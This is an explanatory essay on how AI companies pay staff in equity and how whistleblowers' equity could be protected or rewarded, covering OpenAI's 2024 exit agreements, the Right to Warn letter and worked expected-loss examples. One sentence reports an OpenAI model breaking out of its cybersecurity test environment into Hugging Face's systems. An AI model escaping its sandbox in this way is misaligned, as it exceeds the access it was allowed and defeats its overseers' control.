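# Protecting AI Whistleblowers' Equity and Paying Bounties for Reports of Risk

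## How AI companies pay in equity, and what it means to protect or pay a whistleblower

AI companies pay their employees partly in equity, meaning an ownership stake in the company or a right whose value tracks one. The company sets the terms of that equity and, while it is private, largely controls when anyone can sell. These employees are often the first to learn that an AI system is dangerous. If an employee reports the danger and the company retaliates, the employee may lose equity as well as a job. Reformers have proposed rules that protect the equity of people who report in good faith from the company, and some would also pay people for useful reports.

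AI companies' equity awards are large enough to change employees' behavior. OpenAI pays its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based compensation (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares when the company went public in November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is a mean of about $44 million each, but the mean is a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's holdings because early staff received their shares at far lower prices.

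### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, called the exercise price. If the share is worth more than that, the holder can gain the difference; otherwise the holder has no reason to use the option. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in mid-2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Selected shareholders sold at $25.91 a share that April, and Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public at $83 in November. An option at the average exercise price was therefore worth about $23 a share in April and $80 in November, before tax.

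A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the holder has met certain conditions. The holder pays no exercise price, so the unit keeps some value even when the share price drops. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic's RSUs required a period of service, four years for most awards, and also had a condition that depended on the company's public offering going ahead. An employee could therefore work the full four years and still not have received the shares.

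Sherwood News reported that OpenAI formerly gave employees "profit participation units" instead of RSUs and options, while investors put money into its for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of that subsidiary's profits. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe the units as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Such a unit has value only if profits eventually arrive, or if a buyer thinks they will. Because labels are unreliable, anyone judging how safe a grant is has to read the grant itself. Fortune (2024), for example, called OpenAI employees' holdings restricted stock units when reporting on a sale of them.

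All these forms normally come with vesting, the schedule by which equity becomes the employee's own. Under a common pattern, nothing vests for the first year (the "cliff"), a quarter vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in installments. OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025 to compete for engineers (Walker 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested, which can be a large sum. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026. IBTimes UK put the vested and exercisable part at $50.1 billion, so nearly half still depended on conditions that the holders had yet to meet.

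Employees who leave a company ordinarily lose their unvested equity, even without a hostile clause. The harsher kind of forfeiture, which matters most here, occurs when the company uses a term of the grant or of an exit agreement to take equity without fair payment, sometimes including vested equity. OpenAI threatened departing employees with this kind of forfeiture in exit paperwork that became public in 2024.

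### Why the holder cannot simply sell

Unlike shares in a listed company, shares in a private company don't have a price every trading day or many buyers. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the class of stock it was about to sell had no public market before the offering.

An employee might still find a private buyer, but the company can refuse the sale. OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any direct or indirect transfer of its equity and treats a transfer without consent as void. Employees also need consent to pledge the equity as security for a loan. OpenAI warns against common workarounds, including forward contracts (promises to hand over the shares, or their value, at a later date) and special vehicles that hold the shares for outside investors. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule in its bylaws. A sale without the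 board's approval was void, and the company would not recognize the buyer as a stockholder.

Securities law also restricts the resale of shares that a company has not registered with the authorities. For example, under the agreement of a company linked to OpenAI (2023), holders may not sell within the United States without either a registration or a legal opinion, satisfactory to the company, that the sale does not need one.

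The remaining way to sell is a tender offer, an organized sale in which holders may sell to the company or to investors, usually on terms the company sets. In the 2024 sale that Fortune described, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. About 400 current and former employees stood to benefit, and only people whose units were more than two years old could take part. A holder who fails such a condition, or whom the company leaves out, has no buyer, however highly the equity is valued.

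A public listing weakens this hold gradually. Insiders usually accept a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the offering. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes results early in 2027. From then on, most of them must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly earnings, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but an employee who wants to sell shares before speaking out could have to wait months.

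OpenAI has not listed its shares on a stock exchange. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to do so in 2027, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Until it lists, employees who want to turn their equity into cash depend on sales that the company permits.

### One grant, from offer letter to sale

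Suppose an engineer, Ruth, joins a private AI company that promises her 40,000 restricted stock units (RSUs) in her offer letter. Investors last paid $50 a share, so the recruiter calls it a $2 million grant. A quarter of the units vest after twelve months and the rest in equal quarterly installments over the next three years. The company will deliver shares for vested units only when it goes public or its board approves a share sale.

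Ruth would get nothing from the grant if she resigned in month eleven, but she stays. After thirty months, 25,000 of her units have vested: 10,000 at the cliff and six installments of 2,500. A new funding round has meanwhile raised the price to $120 a unit. On paper, her vested units are worth $3 million and the unvested 15,000 another $1.8 million, but she cannot spend any of it.

That month the board approves a tender offer at $120 and lets each employee sell a fifth of their vested units. Ruth sells 5,000 and receives $600,000 before tax. She can't sell her other 20,000 vested units, worth $2.4 million at the tender price, until there is another sale or a listing. She does not know when that will be, or whether the company would let her take part if she had left by then.

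### Whistleblowers, reports and retaliation

A whistleblower is someone inside or close to an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person able to act on it. Internal reports go to someone within the company, such as a manager, compliance officer or board member. External reports go to a regulator or another outside body or, in the broadest use of the term, to a journalist or the public. The recipient matters because a contract or law may protect a report made to one recipient but not the same report made to another.

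*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the people who helped build a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. It adds that the United States mostly does not require alternatives to whistleblowing, such as outside audits and safety tests before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations among the main instruments for making AI companies more transparent.

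"Someone close to the organization" includes people the company does not employ. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that outside researchers do a large share of the testing of AI models. These researchers rely on access that the company can revoke. Most of them presumably hold no equity, so equity protection would not help them.

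Retaliation is harm that someone suffers because they made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that a contract or law forbids the employer to punish. Dismissal is the obvious form, but an AI company can also cancel an employee's equity grant or leave them out of the next tender offer. It can be hard to prove that the disclosure caused the harm. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders can hardly establish why she was fired, but colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns will have noticed that she was.

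### Shielding, compensating and rewarding

People use "protecting whistleblowers" to mean at least three aims, and a measure that serves one may do little for the others. Ruth's grant illustrates the differences. Suppose she reports a danger in good faith a week after the tender offer, and the company fires her.

Shielding removes a penalty in advance. For example, a term in Ruth's grant might state that the company cannot cancel vested equity over a good-faith report. If the term is enforceable, she keeps her 20,000 vested units without proving why the company dismissed her. Unless the term also covers vesting, she still loses her 15,000 unvested units because she no longer works there. She also may not be able to sell the units she keeps.

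Compensating repairs harm after it happens. Ruth claims that the company dismissed her because of her report, and if she wins, she may recover lost pay and perhaps the value of the units that would have vested. Most anti-retaliation law works this way, and it can in principle cover losses that a simple no-forfeiture term does not. But Ruth has to prove the company's motive, the case may take years, and a court has to value shares that have no market. Sayidali and colleagues similarly object that the AI whistleblower bills before Congress help people who have already spoken up but do little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to.

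Rewarding a whistleblower means paying a bounty for a useful report, whether or not the reporter was harmed. Bullock and Arnold note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, had awarded more than $2.2 billion in bounties by mid-2025. Ruth could receive a bounty and keep her job, or lose her job and receive nothing because the recipient already knew what she reported. Unlike equity protection, a bounty can also go to the outside tester.

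If Ruth's report is accurate and alarming, investors may value the company less, and the units she has kept will lose value along with everyone else's. That loss is neither forfeiture nor retaliation, and only a bounty would offset it. An employee with most of her wealth in one company therefore has a reason to stay silent even if the company would never punish her. It is unclear whether a bounty is a good way to counter that reason, since it may also attract weak claims or draw reports away from the people inside the company who could fix the problem fastest.

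### Dangers that break no law

In most industries, breach of the law works well enough as the test of what a whistleblower should report. It works less well for AI, because many of the dangers that people in the field worry about may be legal to create.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases. A routine internal test then finds that users could, with a little effort, get the model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and it misdescribes the test results in public. Before any disaster, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, though afterward a prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit. An employee who confidentially took the results to a government agency and lost her job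 for it might well have had no legal recourse under the law in mid-2025, when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. American protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of specific forms of wrongdoing, which leaves a gap where AI employees are most likely to need protection. Some protections are broader. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not anyone has broken a law, railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions, and California now protects some warnings about catastrophic AI risks.

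One objection is that the law marks what society has agreed to forbid, so an employee who discloses lawful conduct is overriding her employer's judgment with her own, and possibly exposing valuable trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold concede that a law that is too broad might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. They would therefore limit who may receive the report and how serious the danger must be. They also argue that the law on a new technology usually arrives late. The file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and American courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005. If employees must wait for a statute before they can report a danger, their warnings about a fast-moving technology will tend to come after its release.

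That seems right, but a danger test has drawbacks too. "Substantial and specific" probably excludes highly speculative future harms, as Bullock and Arnold acknowledge, and some of the gravest concerns about advanced AI are about such harms. Someone also has to judge whether the whistleblower's belief was reasonable, meaning that a sensible person with the same knowledge could have thought the report true. That is harder to judge for a forecast of what a model will do than for a false invoice.

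Reports of dangers that break no law pose different problems for shielding, compensating and rewarding whistleblowers. A company can already agree by contract to shield people who make such reports, because the parties can define a protected report more broadly than any statute does. Compensating these people through the courts mostly requires new legislation. The established American bounty programs pay whistleblowers out of, or in proportion to, what the government collects from wrongdoers, so a lawful danger produces no fine from which to pay or calculate a bounty.

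## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn demands of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike's first announcement read, in full, "I resigned." Other former employees had been just as quiet, and on 17 May Piper (2024) gave a likely reason in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It contained a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise, in this case lifelong, not to criticize the company, even with facts that are already public. A former employee who merely acknowledged that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

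### How OpenAI tied vested equity to a signature

On 22 May Vox published a second report with the documents behind the threat. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity. Under those documents, former employees lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, but OpenAI had added the lifelong ban on criticism and the secrecy clause to its exit papers. An employee who read the equity documents carefully might therefore have known that they would have to sign a release, but not what else it would contain.

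Companies usually pay for such promises with severance, money the employee would not otherwise receive. OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, although the incorporation documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most former employees signed under the pressure.

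One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his units and wrote instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his units but had almost no way to sell them. The incorporation documents supported this threat too, because they gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

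The agreements that employees signed on joining OpenAI also put their vested equity at risk, according to Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whose statement the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #8*. An employee whom OpenAI fired for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality, could lose that equity. Hilton credits OpenAI with having since withdrawn the clause.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

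Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years working on governance and forecasting, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. By his own account, the exit paperwork and his correspondence with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign the paperwork. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

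Estimates of the equity Kokotajlo risked differ. Gantt, writing as a Harvard Law School student, puts it at about $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that helps AI whistleblowers, gives nearly $2 million and notes that news outlets estimated between $1.7 million and $2 million. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, which probably conveys the size of the decision better than either dollar figure.

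His refusal preserved his right to criticize OpenAI using public information and his own opinions, but it did not let him reveal what he had seen inside the company. As he pointed out at the time, he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

He kept the equity. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first article. His lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, later referred to the restoration of his equity. Other employees can infer little about their own risk from this outcome, because few could expect a national news story to appear within their 60 days.

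### The apology and the memo of 23 May

OpenAI told Piper that it had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement reflected reality. On 18 May Altman publicly apologized for the provision and wrote that he had not known about it.

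The documents Vox published four days later made that claim harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Altman and Kwon may not have read every clause, but their signatures show that the company's most senior people were responsible for documents containing the threat.

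Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May to release most of them from their non-disparagement terms. The company said it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. CNBC, which saw the same memo, adds that OpenAI promised not to enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues, and to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

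The wording of the release varied in ways that mattered to people who might rely on it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted an email in which the company said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which states an intention but does not end the obligation. Beth Barnes, a former employee then at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only by a document both parties signed. She thought the legal status of an email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter's release lifted the ban on criticism but, as he read its wording, not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone that it had released him.

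AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed their release, out of more than 500 who may have signed. Piper's reporting suggests the release was much wider. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and didn't receive the email, and those who signed earlier could get a release by asking. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her beforehand all told her later that OpenAI had released them. Her evidence is probably the better guide to how many people were released, since people had many reasons not to announce it.

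The memo left other threats in place. The passages that Bloomberg and CNBC quoted did not rule out excluding someone from a tender offer. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise this to people who had refused to sign or had criticized the company. It changed its rules on share sales only in June 2024. A buyback clause, which thezvi describes from a later CNBC report, also let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for the "fair market value" of their interest. Former employees said they had to tell the tax authorities that the fair market value of each grant was $0. OpenAI answered that it had never required a repurchase at that price.

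### Why a threat that OpenAI never carried out could still work

OpenAI's statement that it never took back vested equity may well be true. Even Kokotajlo's case is consistent with this. If his 60 days ran from his departure in April, they ended on 31 May at the earliest, and the company had backed down by then.

But an employee deciding whether to sign the exit papers had to consider what the company might do. She could not easily check whether it had cancelled anyone's equity before, because the secrecy clause stopped earlier leavers from discussing their experience. A clean record would not have told her much either, because the company never has to cancel equity if the threat makes nearly everyone sign and keep quiet.

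The threat could keep people silent even if the loss was unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $170,000, while the right to criticize a former employer brings in no money. For someone with 85% of the family's wealth at stake, the expected loss understates the harm, because losing the equity would be close to ruin. A week was hardly enough time to find a lawyer who could judge whether a court would enforce the terms.

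It is much less certain how many people the threat silenced. Barnes signed the agreement and later sold all her OpenAI equity. She recalled that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and lawyers had since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She thought three other pressures did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. This is one person's recollection, and she had no OpenAI equity left to lose. Still, most people who received the release email did not immediately comment in public, as one would expect if other pressures remained or if many of them had nothing they wanted to say.

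### The letter of 4 June

Twelve days after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. TIME reported that eleven of them were from OpenAI and that six withheld their names. All four current OpenAI employees who signed were anonymous. Kokotajlo helped organize the letter, and Lessig represented the group without charge.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have weak obligations to share this knowledge. It also argues that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The signatories therefore asked companies developing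 advanced AI to make four commitments.

**No ban on risk-related criticism.** A company would stop signing or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, and would promise not to retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". It could meet the first commitment by deleting a clause and writing to everyone who had signed it, much as OpenAI had just done. But it could keep a non-disparagement term for other subjects, and the letter does not define "risk-related". An employee who criticizes a chief executive's honesty might reasonably think she is talking about risk, and the company might disagree.

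The company would set up an anonymous channel for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The channel would have to be "verifiably anonymous", so presumably employees could check for themselves that nobody could trace a report. The signatories do not specify who would choose the independent organization, or whether anyone receiving a report would have to investigate or answer it. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee when a report concerns a test result that only a few people know about.

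**Freedom to raise concerns openly.** Under the third commitment, the company would support a culture of open criticism and let people take concerns to the same three recipients or to the public. The signatories accepted that trade secrets and other intellectual property must remain "appropriately protected", but did not propose who would decide what is appropriate. This is a large condition, because a company could plausibly claim that almost anything about an unreleased model is a trade secret, including its safety test results. An employee who had to leave all that out might have little to warn about.

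The fourth commitment is not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public. This gives a company a reason to create such a process, because it would then get the first chance to deal with a concern. But much depends on what counts as "adequate" and "failed". If a board acknowledges a report and does nothing for three months while a release date approaches, the employee and the company will probably disagree about whether the process has failed, and the letter names nobody to settle the disagreement.

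All four would be voluntary promises, and the signatories did not ask companies to write them into employment contracts. Their financial demands were only to protect what employees already had. They did not ask for a bounty, or for compensation if a company broke its promises.

### What counts as a "vested economic benefit"

The phrase covers the threat in OpenAI's standard exit agreements. A company would break the first commitment if it canceled someone's vested units because that person had criticized its safety record.

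The wording less clearly protects access to tender offers. "Hindering" is broader than "canceling", and keeping someone out of the only available sale surely hinders the benefit of owning the units. That seems the natural reading, especially as Vox had reported this threat two weeks earlier. But a company's lawyers could argue that only the units had vested and that a place in a sale was always at the company's discretion, as OpenAI's documents stated. A forced buyback at a low price is open to the same doubt. Mentioning tender offers and forced buybacks by name would have removed it.

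Unvested equity is outside the first commitment altogether. Ruth, for example, could lose all her unvested units without the company breaking this promise.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows why that matters. As thezvi recounts his version of events, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security, received a warning for it, and later lost his job shortly before the first part of his equity, worth close to $1 million, was due to vest. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, but he recalls hearing that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. If his account is accurate, the company retaliated against him for an internal report, yet he had no vested benefit for it to hinder.

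The fourth commitment contains a wider promise, that the company "will not retaliate", which could in principle protect unvested equity as well. But it applies to people who have published confidential information after other processes failed, so the signatories' most explicit protection against retaliation covers the disclosures that companies fear most. Someone who takes a concern privately to the board would have to rely on the third commitment, in which the company promises to "allow" such reports. Punishing a report is arguably a way of not allowing it, but that is a weak basis for claiming a million dollars.

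Employees who resign in order to speak can also lose equity that has not yet vested. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after four months with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested. He lost his equity under the ordinary vesting schedule, not through retaliation, and the four commitments would not have prevented this.

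### The companies' replies and the dispute over confidentiality

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four commitments in its public reply. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society. She also cited an anonymous hotline, available since April, and a new safety committee. A hotline that led only to the company would not have met the second commitment, which requires access to regulators and an independent organization. Google declined to comment.

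Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected in much more detail. He accepted that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he thought disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgment. He also feared the letter would undermine an understanding he valued, under which AI companies had let employees talk freely in public about the risks of AI as long as they did not leak. If safety researchers reserved a right to disclose, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

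Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her views before launches, even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply answers only part of the objection, since stopping a launch internally is very different from publishing what someone said in an internal discussion. "Carte blanche" is also an exaggeration, given the conditions the signatories accepted. But those conditions take full effect only once an adequate process exists, and Achiam is right that until then a great deal would depend on one employee's judgment.

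Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) raises another doubt, that the group made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the *New York Times* that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have had little more to report, or confidentiality may have kept them from saying more. Outsiders could not tell which, and that uncertainty is an argument for the channel to regulators in the second commitment.

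The confidentiality objection applies strongly to the fourth commitment but hardly at all to the first, because a company can refuse to let employees publish its secrets and still promise never to touch the vested equity of someone who criticizes it. thezvi, who thinks the fourth commitment goes too far, separates three penalties that a leaker might face: dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit for damages. He considers it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who sound an alarm. Hilton wrote that even after OpenAI withdrew the forfeiture clause, employees might still fear that the company would fire and sue them. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from warning regulators.

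## Working out what an employee stands to lose by reporting

OpenAI's exit papers put vested equity at risk, but an employee who reports a danger can lose money in at least six other ways. To estimate what she could lose, she has to find the terms that allow each loss, work out how large it would be, and judge how likely the company is to impose it.

| Route of loss | What to look for | Where to look |
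|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of vested equity | Conditions such as an unsigned release or dismissal for "cause" | Equity plan, grant agreement, exit papers, founding documents of any company that holds the units |
| Unvested equity lost on dismissal | Vesting dates, and any exception for people dismissed without cause | Grant agreement, offer letter |
| Forced repurchase | The company's right to buy equity back, and who sets the price | Equity plan, grant agreement, bylaws |
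| Short option-exercise window | The number of days a leaver has to buy the shares | Option agreement, equity plan |
| Exclusion from share sales | Who may sell, and who decides | Transfer rules in the plan or bylaws, terms of past tender offers |
| Legal costs | Arbitration clauses, damages for breach, rules on who pays the lawyers | Employment, confidentiality and exit agreements |
| Lost future pay | Salary, bonus and the new grants she could expect | Offer letter, bonus plan, past grant letters |

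An employee should read the definition of "cause" most closely. If it includes any breach of confidentiality, as OpenAI's once did, the company may be able to treat the report itself as grounds for taking her equity. The grant agreement may also refer to a longer plan that she has never seen. She should ask for it when she receives the grant, because a request made shortly before an anonymous report could help the company identify her.

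A forced repurchase can cost an employee almost nothing or nearly everything, depending on the price. Suppose Ruth has 20,000 vested units, currently priced at $120 each. If her company bought them back at the $50 investors paid when she joined, she would lose $1.4 million. Even at $120, she would miss any later rise in their value.

A short exercise window can cost an employee as much as having her equity cancelled. Suppose she has 20,000 vested options with an exercise price of $10, in a private company whose shares are worth $100. If she has 90 days to exercise them after leaving, she must raise $200,000 in that time. She may also owe tax on a paper gain of $1.8 million, and she can't sell any shares to pay the exercise price or the tax. If she can't raise the money, the options lapse.

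### An expected loss of $595,000

Suppose Karim, an engineer at a private AI company, is thinking of reporting a danger. He holds $2.0 million in vested equity and $1.5 million in unvested equity. He guesses that if he reports it, there is a 25% chance the company will dismiss him, a 5% chance it will cancel his vested equity, and a 20% chance it will exclude him from share sales. He thinks exclusion would cost him 30% of the value of his vested equity, because he would wait longer for his money and might get a worse price. These probabilities are illustrative.

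Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which is the average loss if many people in Karim's position made the same report.

| Loss | Calculation | Expected loss | Protection that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | 25% × $1.5 million | $375,000 | Vesting that continues after a dismissal for reporting |
| Canceled vested equity | 5% × $2.0 million | $100,000 | A term that bars forfeiture |
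| Exclusion from share sales | 20% × 30% × $2.0 million | $120,000 | Guaranteed access to sales |
| Total | | $595,000 | |

Unvested equity accounts for 63% of Karim's total expected loss. If the company promised never to cancel vested equity and never to exclude anyone from a sale, Karim would still face an expected loss of $375,000. If it promised only never to cancel vested equity, the most obvious remedy for OpenAI's exit papers, the expected loss would be $495,000.

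Continued vesting removes the full $375,000 from what Karim stands to lose only if the other two protections also cover the units that vest this way. Otherwise the company could let his remaining units vest and then cancel them or keep him from selling them. The protection is also worth less if he has to prove that the company dismissed him because of his report. With an even chance of proving it, he can expect about half the benefit.

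The $595,000 is an average of different outcomes. Suppose the company cancels equity or blocks sales, but never both, and only when it has also dismissed the reporter. Karim then has a 75% chance of losing nothing, a 20% chance of losing $2.1 million, and a 5% chance of losing all $3.5 million. These still average $595,000, but someone with a mortgage and few other savings would reasonably pay more attention to the 5% chance of losing it all.

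The probabilities should include only the risk that the report adds. If Karim already had a 5% chance of losing his job that year, the report adds 20 percentage points rather than 25, and the expected loss of unvested equity falls to $300,000. Retaliation rates from 30 past cases can provide a rough check, but how the company has treated its own critics is probably more informative.

The total also leaves out legal costs and future pay. If dismissal would cost Karim $1.0 million in salary and new grants before he found an equivalent job, plus $100,000 in legal fees, a 25% chance of dismissal adds $275,000 and brings the total to $870,000. He might later recover some of this through a retaliation claim, but he would have to pay his lawyer and rent in the meantime.

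Adding unvested equity to lost future pay may count the same money twice, because unvested equity is itself future pay. Karim has not yet done the work for it, and another company might give him a new grant for the same years. A new employer is less likely to replace the equity's growth in value since the original grant. Ruth's 15,000 unvested units were worth $750,000 when she joined and are worth $1.8 million now. If a competitor gave her a new $750,000 grant, she would still be $1.05 million worse off.

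### How the answer changes with the employee

Unvested equity does not dominate for everyone. In the next table each row changes only the inputs named in it.

| Employee | Unvested equity | Cancellation | Exclusion from sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | $375,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $595,000 |
| Recent hire: $0.2 million vested, $3.3 million unvested | $825,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $847,000 |
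| Long-serving employee: $3.3 million vested, $0.2 million unvested | $50,000 | $165,000 | $198,000 | $413,000 |
| Former employee: $2.0 million vested, nothing unvested | $0 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 |
| Karim, with a 20% chance of cancellation | $375,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 | $895,000 |
| Karim, when anyone can sell on a stock exchange | $375,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $475,000 |
| Karim, if he resigns in order to speak | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $1,720,000 |

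The recent hire and the long-serving employee each hold $3.5 million in equity, but they need different protection. A ban on canceling vested equity is worth only $10,000 to the recent hire. The long-serving employee and the former employee, whom the company can no longer dismiss, both gain most from guaranteed access to share sales.

At Karim's probabilities, unvested equity is the largest concern unless an employee's vested equity is worth more than about 2.3 times their unvested equity. That ratio depends heavily on the guessed probabilities. If the chance of dismissal were 10% instead of 25%, Karim's expected loss of unvested equity would be $150,000, less than the $220,000 from the other two routes. A report that the company could not trace to him would lower all three probabilities. Halving them would reduce his expected loss by $297,500, nearly as much as the two vested-equity protections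 and a modest severance payment combined.

Resignation is the most expensive choice in the table because it turns a 25% chance of losing the unvested equity into a certainty.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Announcing his resignation on X, he warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

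Nothing in Coxon's account suggests retaliation. He decided on his own to leave, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Coxon also rejects the label "whistleblower", saying he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say privately. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.

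A rule against retaliation would therefore not have saved his grant. Some resignations are closer to dismissals, as when a company makes a reporter's job intolerable until she quits. A good contract term should cover those, but Coxon described no such treatment.

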